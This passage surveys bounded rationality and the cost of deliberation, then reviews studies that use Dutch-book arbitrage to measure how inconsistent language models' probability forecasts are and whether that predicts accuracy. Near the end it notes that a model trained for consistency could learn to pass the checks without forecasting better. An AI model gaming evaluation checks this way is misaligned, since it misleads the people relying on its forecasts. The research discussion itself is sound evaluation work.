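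Hacking did not find the regress paradoxical. He thought one could count the cost of any number of levels of thinking, provided one was willing "to disregard the cost of thinking out the ultimate meta-decision". His example was a programmer choosing between an exact solution and an estimate from random samples. The choice takes ten minutes with a pencil, and the computer then runs for hours. Hacking observed that practical estimates of cost are only good to one or two per cent, so the ten minutes can be disregarded if the run takes about eight hours, of which they are 2 per cent.

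The reply is convincing for the programmer but fails for Hacking's own bettor. To reach the verdict "six or fewer", the man has to multiply 0.4 by 2 and 0.2 by 4, notice that no guess is worth more than 80 cents, add three amounts, subtract 80 cents and divide by 25 cents. At 25 cents each, these seven steps cost $1.75, which is more than the answer is worth to him and more than any calculation the planning could recommend would cost. Even if he could then do the multiplication for free, he would end up with 65 cents, when he could have had 80 by guessing at once.

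He could spread the cost of planning over many comparisons. If he faces a hundred, one round of planning costs him less than 2 cents per comparison and may give him a simple rule, such as "work it out if the numbers are short". A limited agent might also use a quick check that returns only "think" or "act", and repeat it after each stretch of thinking. When the check returns "think", the agent can consider anything, including how best to consider it, so this design doesn't limit the levels of reflection. It avoids the regress because the check is more like a reflex than a deliberation. The agent will sometimes stop thinking too early or too late, and more often if the check is poor.

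In the 1970s Good distinguished "Type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "Type II" rationality, which maximises it after allowing for the cost of thinking. His evolving probabilities, which Garber rejected, suit a chess program. The position already determines the result of perfect play, but the probability the program assigns to winning has to change as it searches. Type II rationality does not end the regress by itself, since applying it takes effort too, and someone who follows it eventually has to rely on a judgment she has not examined. It also leaves her open to Dutch books, because she should leave a conflict among her credences alone if finding and repairing it would take more effort than the likely loss justifies.

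### A model that contains every level

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) aims to show that economists can consistently assume that people of limited rationality choose the best way of deciding. He begins with someone who can take either $100 or an amount given by a complicated function, such as one that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person knows the function's definition but not its value. Following an approach he credits to Hacking, Lipman lets the person assign positive probability to logically impossible states until a calculation rules them out.

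The value of the primality test again depends on the person's starting credences. At even odds, both options are worth $100, and he would get $150 on average if he knew the answer, so he should pay up to $50 for the test. But if the number is odd and he knows that about one in 575 odd numbers of that length is prime, he should take the uncertain amount, and the test is worth about 17 cents.

Lipman builds the regress into the model. The modeller starts with the two plain options and adds every way of finding out more about them, such as running the test. The person may be unsure about these as well, perhaps because he doesn't know whether his calculator can handle 500 digits, so the modeller adds ways of finding *that* out, and so on, level by level. The finite levels are not always enough, because a plan that draws on each level in turn, without end, belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore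 continues past them, using the infinite ordinal numbers of set theory, and proves that the construction eventually stops growing. At that stage the model contains every way the person could resolve his uncertainty, and also his uncertainty about each of those ways. The finite levels suffice if each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many sources of uncertainty, and if the number of steps is limited.

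The person then chooses whatever looks best to him, without working through the levels himself. Lipman argues that assuming he chooses this way loses nothing, since any further reflection on the choice is already among the options, and no one could explain why a person would pick something that looked worse.

This removes the inconsistency for the modeller, but it still assumes, as Hacking did, that the last step, acting on how things look, takes no effort. Lipman also stresses that the proof does not show how to find the right model for a given person. It takes the person's view of the options as given, and that view can depend on how they are presented. Someone with 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the first is worse than the second if they are listed next to each other, but not if the second has moved to row 20,000. No procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some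 uncertainty always remains. Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) instead starts from a person's preferences and derives the states she treats as possible.

If Lipman's person has a single probability function over his states, no set of bets he would accept loses in every state, so he is coherent by Hacking's test. Someone who has run the primality test can still beat him. But the existence proof hardly restricts how the person sees his options, so it also applies to people whose valuations are inconsistent and whom anyone could exploit.

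### Programs that pay for their own running time

In two 2010 papers, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass let each player in a game choose a program instead of an action. The player's payoff depends on what the programs do and what they cost to run. One of the papers applies the model to a single decision-maker and defines the value of computational information, a counterpart of the value of information in Good's theorem.

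Counting the cost of computation changes some familiar results. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Suppose choosing at random takes more computation than always playing the same move, and this slightly reduces a player's payoff. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as choosing at random even before the reduction, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass proved that equilibria exist in a wide class of games if randomising doesn't reduce payoffs in this way.

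A program may use some of its steps to decide how to use the rest. The regress then happens inside the program, and these steps count against the player like any others. But the effort of choosing the program doesn't count, and choosing the best one may be harder than solving the original problem.

On their approach, we might also charge the bookie for thinking. Suppose a bettor values a $1 bet on a long tautology at 90 cents and sells it at that price. She loses 10 cents, but a bookie who must spend $5 to recognise the tautology has no reason to buy the bet. This protects her only if stakes are limited. At a stake of $1,000, the bookie gains $100 and makes $95 after paying the $5.

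Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave the choice of program to the designer. In 1995 they defined a program as *bounded optimal* if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the intended environment. One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail using several handwriting recognisers, some quick and some accurate. If the time available for each letter is fixed, the machine should run the most accurate recogniser that will finish in time. If the time varies unpredictably, it should run a quick one first and then slower ones until time runs out.

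The sorting machine faces no regress because it never has to work out how to decide. Its designers did that in advance, and their effort is spread over every letter it sorts. But bounded optimality cannot guide an agent in the middle of a decision. Also, for most tasks more complicated than sorting mail, nobody knows how to find the optimal program or prove that a given program is optimal.

The definition of bounded optimality doesn't require a program to have coherent credences, or any credences at all. Some programs have done well with incoherent ones. Russell and Eric Wefald wrote a program for the board game Othello that estimated how much each further step of search would improve its choice of move, and searched only where the estimate justified the time. By 1991 it was about thirteen times as efficient as the standard search method. Estimates of this kind often don't average out over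 the possible results, as Good's theorem assumes they do, and some are not proper probabilities. Making them coherent would have taken computing time that the program could use for the game.

A program that sells bets would have a stronger reason to be coherent. Suppose that checking a new price against its old ones costs 1 cent, and that an inconsistent price loses 20 cents to any customer who is looking for one. If every unchecked price were inconsistent but only one customer in a hundred looked, checking would save 0.2 cents on average, which is less than it costs. If one customer in ten looked, checking would save 2 cents on average, and the best program would check every price.

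## Arbitrage in language-model forecasts, and whether consistency brings accuracy

People ask language models for the probabilities of election results, price movements and scientific milestones. A model usually answers each question in a separate session, without comparing the new forecast with its earlier ones, so its forecasts may be inconsistent. Anyone can test for this by treating the forecasts as a bettor's prices and looking for a Dutch book against them.

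This test is useful because it can be applied before the outcomes are known. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 that Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028, and 0.9 that it will not. Nobody can tell how accurate these forecasts are until the deadline passes, but they are inconsistent. Exactly one of the two statements will turn out true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.1.

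Researchers can also score a model on past questions, but the answers may be in its training data or turn up in a web search. Paleka et al. (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many forms of such leakage make these results hard to trust. Past questions are also scarce for new kinds of events. Before 2020, for instance, there was little to test a pandemic forecaster on.

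In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the Dutch book to measure how inconsistent a model's forecasts are, and asked whether this measure predicts accuracy. If it does, researchers could rank forecasters on questions about 2028 without waiting years for the answers.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The rate of loss of a Dutch book is the sure loss divided by what the bettor puts at risk. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule, so prices move against the trader as he buys. A trader who moves the price of a sentence from p to r gains ln r − ln p dollars if the sentence is true, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it is false.

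These gains come from a *scoring rule*, a formula that rewards a forecaster for putting high probability on what happens. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of that probability. The trader's gain is therefore the score of his forecast minus the score of the one he replaced.

An arbitrageur replaces a set of forecasts with a consistent set. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest total gain he can guarantee by doing so, however the questions turn out.

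Suppose a model assigns probability p to a statement P and probability q to its negation. The arbitrageur replaces these with r and 1 − r, and the score counts each question once.

- If P is true, the score on P rises from ln p to ln r. "Not P" is false, so the score on it goes from ln(1 − q) to ln r. The total gain is 2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q)).
- If P is false, the same reasoning gives a total gain of 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q).

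Raising r increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the arbitrageur guarantees the most by making them equal. That requires

r / (1 − r) = √(p(1 − q)) / √((1 − p)q).

Let S be the sum of the two square roots. Since r and 1 − r add up to 1, r = √(p(1 − q)) / S. Putting this into either gain leaves

guaranteed profit = −2 ln S = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

S equals 1 when p and q add up to 1 and is smaller otherwise, so the profit is zero exactly when the forecasts are consistent. If both forecasts are 0.6, S is about 0.980. The arbitrageur moves both to 0.5 and gains about $0.041, whether or not P is true.

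The measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P add up to 1.1 and allow a profit of 0.010. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but allow a profit of 0.057. In the second pair, the first forecast puts the odds on P at about 8 to 1 and the second implies 99 to 1, a much larger disagreement than the 0.1 gap suggests. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a violation if the profit is at least 0.01.

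For two paraphrases of one statement, the same calculation applies with q in place of 1 − q. If the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.4, the arbitrageur moves both to 0.555 and is guaranteed a profit of 0.095.

A conditional question such as "Will she win the election, given that she wins the nomination?" is void if she isn't nominated, and the forecast isn't scored. Suppose a model gives her 0.5 for the nomination, 0.5 for the election given the nomination, and 0.35 for winning both. The first two forecasts imply 0.25 for winning both. The guaranteed profit is about 0.012, the same as for two paraphrases at 0.25 and 0.35.

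### Ten checks and an allowance for noise

Paleka and colleagues apply the measure to ten kinds of logical relation. Here f is the model's forecast.

| Check | What consistent forecasts satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | f(P) = f(Q), if P and Q are equivalent |
| Consequence | f(P) ≤ f(Q), if P entails Q |
| And | f(P and Q) is at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q), and at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 |
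| Or | f(P or Q) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q), and at most their sum |
| And-or | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P and Q) + f(P or Q) |
| But | f(P or Q) = f(P) + f(Q and not P) |
| Conditional | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given P and Q) = f(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) |

These tests are all elementary and none requires a long proof, so a model that fails them can't be excused as Good and Hacking excused someone who doesn't know a remote digit of pi.

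Still, a forecaster's answers vary slightly from one run to the next, and an election model shouldn't be judged harshly for giving a candidate 48 per cent on one run and 50 on another. The paper's second measure, called frequentist, allows for this noise. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world n times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Even if the simulations are perfect, the estimate for an event with true probability t has a variance of t(1 − t)/n, so forecasts for P and "not P" will rarely add up to exactly 1.

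For a negation pair, the measure is the size of the gap divided by its typical size under this model, leaving out n:

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)).

The formula includes 0.001 under the root to avoid division by zero. A pair fails when the result exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. The cutoff was chosen to be close to the one for arbitrage.

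### The 2024 experiments

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions that were resolved after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions that closed between May and August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. They also had language models write questions from news articles published that July and August. Articles mostly report things that happened, so nearly all the answers would have been yes. GPT-4o therefore varied the questions, for example by turning one about India's winter harvest into others about Pakistan's and Turkey's. A model with web access supplied the answers, and Paleka and colleagues put its error rate below 5 per cent. This produced 2,621 questions, and they used 1,000 of them.

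GPT-4o then combined the questions into groups that fit each check. It scored pairs for relevance to avoid combining unrelated questions, such as SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A further call rejected groups whose questions were not related as intended, which left 500 groups per check. Each model answered each question separately, with and without a request to reason first.

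The models tested, all now outdated, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The paper described o1-mini as one of the best reasoning models of its time, yet it violated the negation check on 58 per cent of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52 per cent of those from the news. It did better on the consequence check, with violation rates of 27 and 18 per cent respectively.

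For each forecaster, meaning a model with a particular style of prompt, they compared the average guaranteed profit with the Brier score. The Brier score is averaged over questions, so a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that more inconsistent forecasters were reliably less accurate. The last column gives the result for a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent.

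| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% for everything pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
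| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | no |

With the noise-based measure, the correlations for all checks together rise to 0.85 and 0.66.

Some of this correlation probably reflects general ability, since a better model tends to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the arbitrage figures. The sample is also small. The paper lists fifteen forecasters, many of which are the same model with two prompts. Even if all fifteen were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.16 to 0.86. Paleka and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold for later models.

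### What consistency cannot show

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. By the conditions above, it also passes four others. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which gives the arbitrageur 0.069. It also fails the other conditional check, and these two checks tracked accuracy best across both sets of questions. That makes some sense, because a model cannot pass them by hedging.

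A wider range of consistency checks exposes a forecaster who hedges, but not one who is dogmatic. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. This forecaster is coherent whatever events one asks about, just as someone who guesses a digit of pi and becomes certain of it is coherent on Hacking's axioms. So no set of consistency checks, however large, can establish that a forecaster is accurate.

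Inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than they could be, because some consistent set would score better whatever happened, but the guaranteed gain is usually small compared with ordinary error. For forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, it is 0.041 in logarithmic score. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are consistent, so no such gain is available, but if the event doesn't happen they score about 3.2 worse over the two questions than forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5.

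### Adjusting forecasts to remove the arbitrage

The calculation that finds the largest guaranteed profit also finds the consistent forecasts that earn it, and these can be used to correct the model's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to do this. It takes a question, writes a related one such as its negation, gets the model's forecasts for both, and returns the arbitrageur's forecast for the original question.

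The result can still be inconsistent. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the program returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, because it compares the first with the second and the second with the third. Repeating the procedure on its own output narrows the gap, but with all ten checks the estimated cost per question rises from 2 cents for one round to about 2,500 dollars for four.

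They therefore tried only a few checks, with GPT-4o mini as the starting model. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

| Adjustment | Average guaranteed profit, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.017 | 0.173 |

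Each adjustment reduced violations of the check it targeted. Adjusting for negation cut negation violations from 43 to 9 per cent, but violations of the "and" check rose from 20 to 65 per cent and the forecasts became less accurate. Adjusting for paraphrase or expected evidence came with somewhat better Brier scores. The authors conclude that the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks the program had not used.

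The arbitrageur's forecasts are certain to score better than the originals in total over the related questions, but a user cares about only one of those questions, and the forecast for that one can get worse. Suppose a user asks about P, the model forecasts both P and "not P" at 0.6, and the program moves both to 0.5. If P turns out true, the score on P gets worse by 0.182 and the score on "not P" improves by 0.223, so the total improves by 0.041.

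*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an election example. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second outcome entails the first, so at least one forecast is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast worse, because that forecast was exactly right.

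### When the fault is in the questions

Some violations may come from the questions rather than the forecasting model. A language model writes the related questions, and their detailed terms for deciding the answer have to match as well as their titles. Paleka and colleagues give an example that their checking step should reject. "At least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" entails "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050" only if we assume that the world's population will be at least 6 billion. A mismatch remains in their own sample question about SpaceX, whose title asks about a landing on Mars before 2030 while its terms allow one up to 31 December 2030.

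Small mismatches between paired questions can produce a violation. Suppose two questions are meant to be negations of each other, but their terms leave a 10 per cent chance that the answer to both is no. A perfect forecaster might then give each a probability of 0.45. The formula for negation pairs gives a profit of just over 0.01, so the forecaster fails the check even though its forecasts are correct.

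Later work deals with this in two ways. The first is to audit the questions. Yuan and colleagues had a language model judge whether the questions in each generated group were related as intended. It rejected 35 of the 404 groups in which exactly one of several outcomes was supposed to happen. The researchers then read 150 of the approved groups and found no errors, so the true error rate for each kind of relation is probably below 6 per cent.

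The other way is to choose events whose logical relations are obvious. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of the next day's return on a share, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. They divided the range of returns into four intervals with edges at −1, 0 and 1. Their 14 events were all the combinations of these intervals except none and all four. They asked about each event separately, then used a computer to search for the best book against all 14 forecasts at once, instead of checking one rule at a time.

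The measure of arbitrage here is the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to the interval from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the interval from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the combined interval from −1 to 1. Buying bets on the two parts and selling one on the whole, with a stake of a third of a dollar on each, earns about 1.1 cents whatever the share does.

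The study covered fifteen models and 100 combinations of share and date from late 2025. The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. This is better evidence than the 2024 correlations in one respect, because badly written questions cannot explain it. But the task is narrow, and one skill could account for much of both results. Each prompt listed the last 60 daily returns, so a model that read them carefully would tend to produce forecasts that were both sensible and consistent. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve both scores.

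In the same experiments, consistency depended on things that should not matter. Adding questions that linked two shares raised the profit, as did telling GPT-OSS-120B how to make its forecast or giving it a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may not reflect beliefs in any meaningful sense. One of the three tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities attach to events or to the words that describe them.

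### Newer models and the source of the gains

Training a model to forecast well may also make it more consistent overall, though not on every check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The guaranteed profit from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15 per cent overall. It fell by 75 per cent on the "and" check and 67 per cent on the consequence check, but rose by 46 per cent on the negation check, which tests arguably the simplest rule.

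The opposite experiment imposes consistency and measures accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* trains models against a bookie. It also tests a method that needs less computation, moving an untrained model's answers to the nearest consistent ones. It reports that on 206 pairs of factual statements, this method raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent but lowered it on paraphrase pairs from 50.0 to 46.8. The untrained models were close to guessing on the paraphrases, so making their answers agree was little help. Training against the bookie gave 84.8 per cent accuracy on facts, slightly above the comparison model's 83.2.

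Yuan and colleagues ran the most informative test so far, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025) with web search. They used 1,587 questions that appeared in May, June and early July 2026, well after the model's training data ended, and had another model write several related questions for each. GPT-5.1 was still far from consistent. The model's forecasts for a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the root-mean-square gap between their sum and 1 was about 0.22.

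They compared several ways of revising the forecasts:

| Revision of GPT-5.1's forecasts | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | none left |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts, given the rules | +4.0% | none left |
| Average ten separate runs | −6.6% | cut by about half |
| Train a second model on the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | cut by more than 80% |
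| The same, without rewarding consistency | −9.7% | cut by about 40–50% |
| The same as the full method, without the reasoning | −2.7% | cut by about 80% |

A lower Brier score is better, so reconciling its forecasts made GPT-5.1's predictions worse. The model satisfied every rule once it had the list, which suggests that the original inconsistency came largely from answering the questions separately.

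The last three rows separate consistency from accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues stopped rewarding consistency, the second model was just as accurate, within the margin of error. When they withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts, the model stayed nearly as consistent but lost most of the gain in accuracy. In another version, they gave it ten runs of the same question instead of related questions, and accuracy still improved by 8.9 per cent. So in this experiment the gain in accuracy came mainly from weighing the reasons behind several forecasts, and the logical relations between questions made little detectable difference.

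More consistent models tend to be more accurate, but forcing forecasts to be consistent does not improve their accuracy much. Averaging ten runs helps to explain why. Random variation between runs makes forecasts both less accurate and less consistent, and averaging reduces it. Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set removes the inconsistency but only part of the error.

The experiment also suggests why adjusting for negation did not help in 2024. If a model were consistent, its forecasts for a question and for its negation would have the same Brier score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. An adjustment that weights the two equally pulls the better forecast towards the worse one. GPT-4o mini may have had the same weakness, though Paleka and colleagues did not test for it.

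Yuan and colleagues still think that consistency matters apart from accuracy, because someone who has to act on two contradictory forecasts does not know which to use. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training models for consistency, using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, which can be calculated without knowing the answers to the questions. But a model could learn to pass the consistency checks without forecasting any better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent passes many of them. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random, or having an opponent look for the ones the model is likely to fail.

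They also published a test of 3,000 groups of questions about events up to the start of 2028, and the answers are not yet known. GPT-4o failed the negation check on 49 per cent of the relevant groups, the conditional check on 66 per cent and the consequence check on 7 per cent. Once the answers are in, researchers can test whether models that were more consistent in advance were also more accurate over several years. The 2024 experiments could not show this because their questions closed within months.
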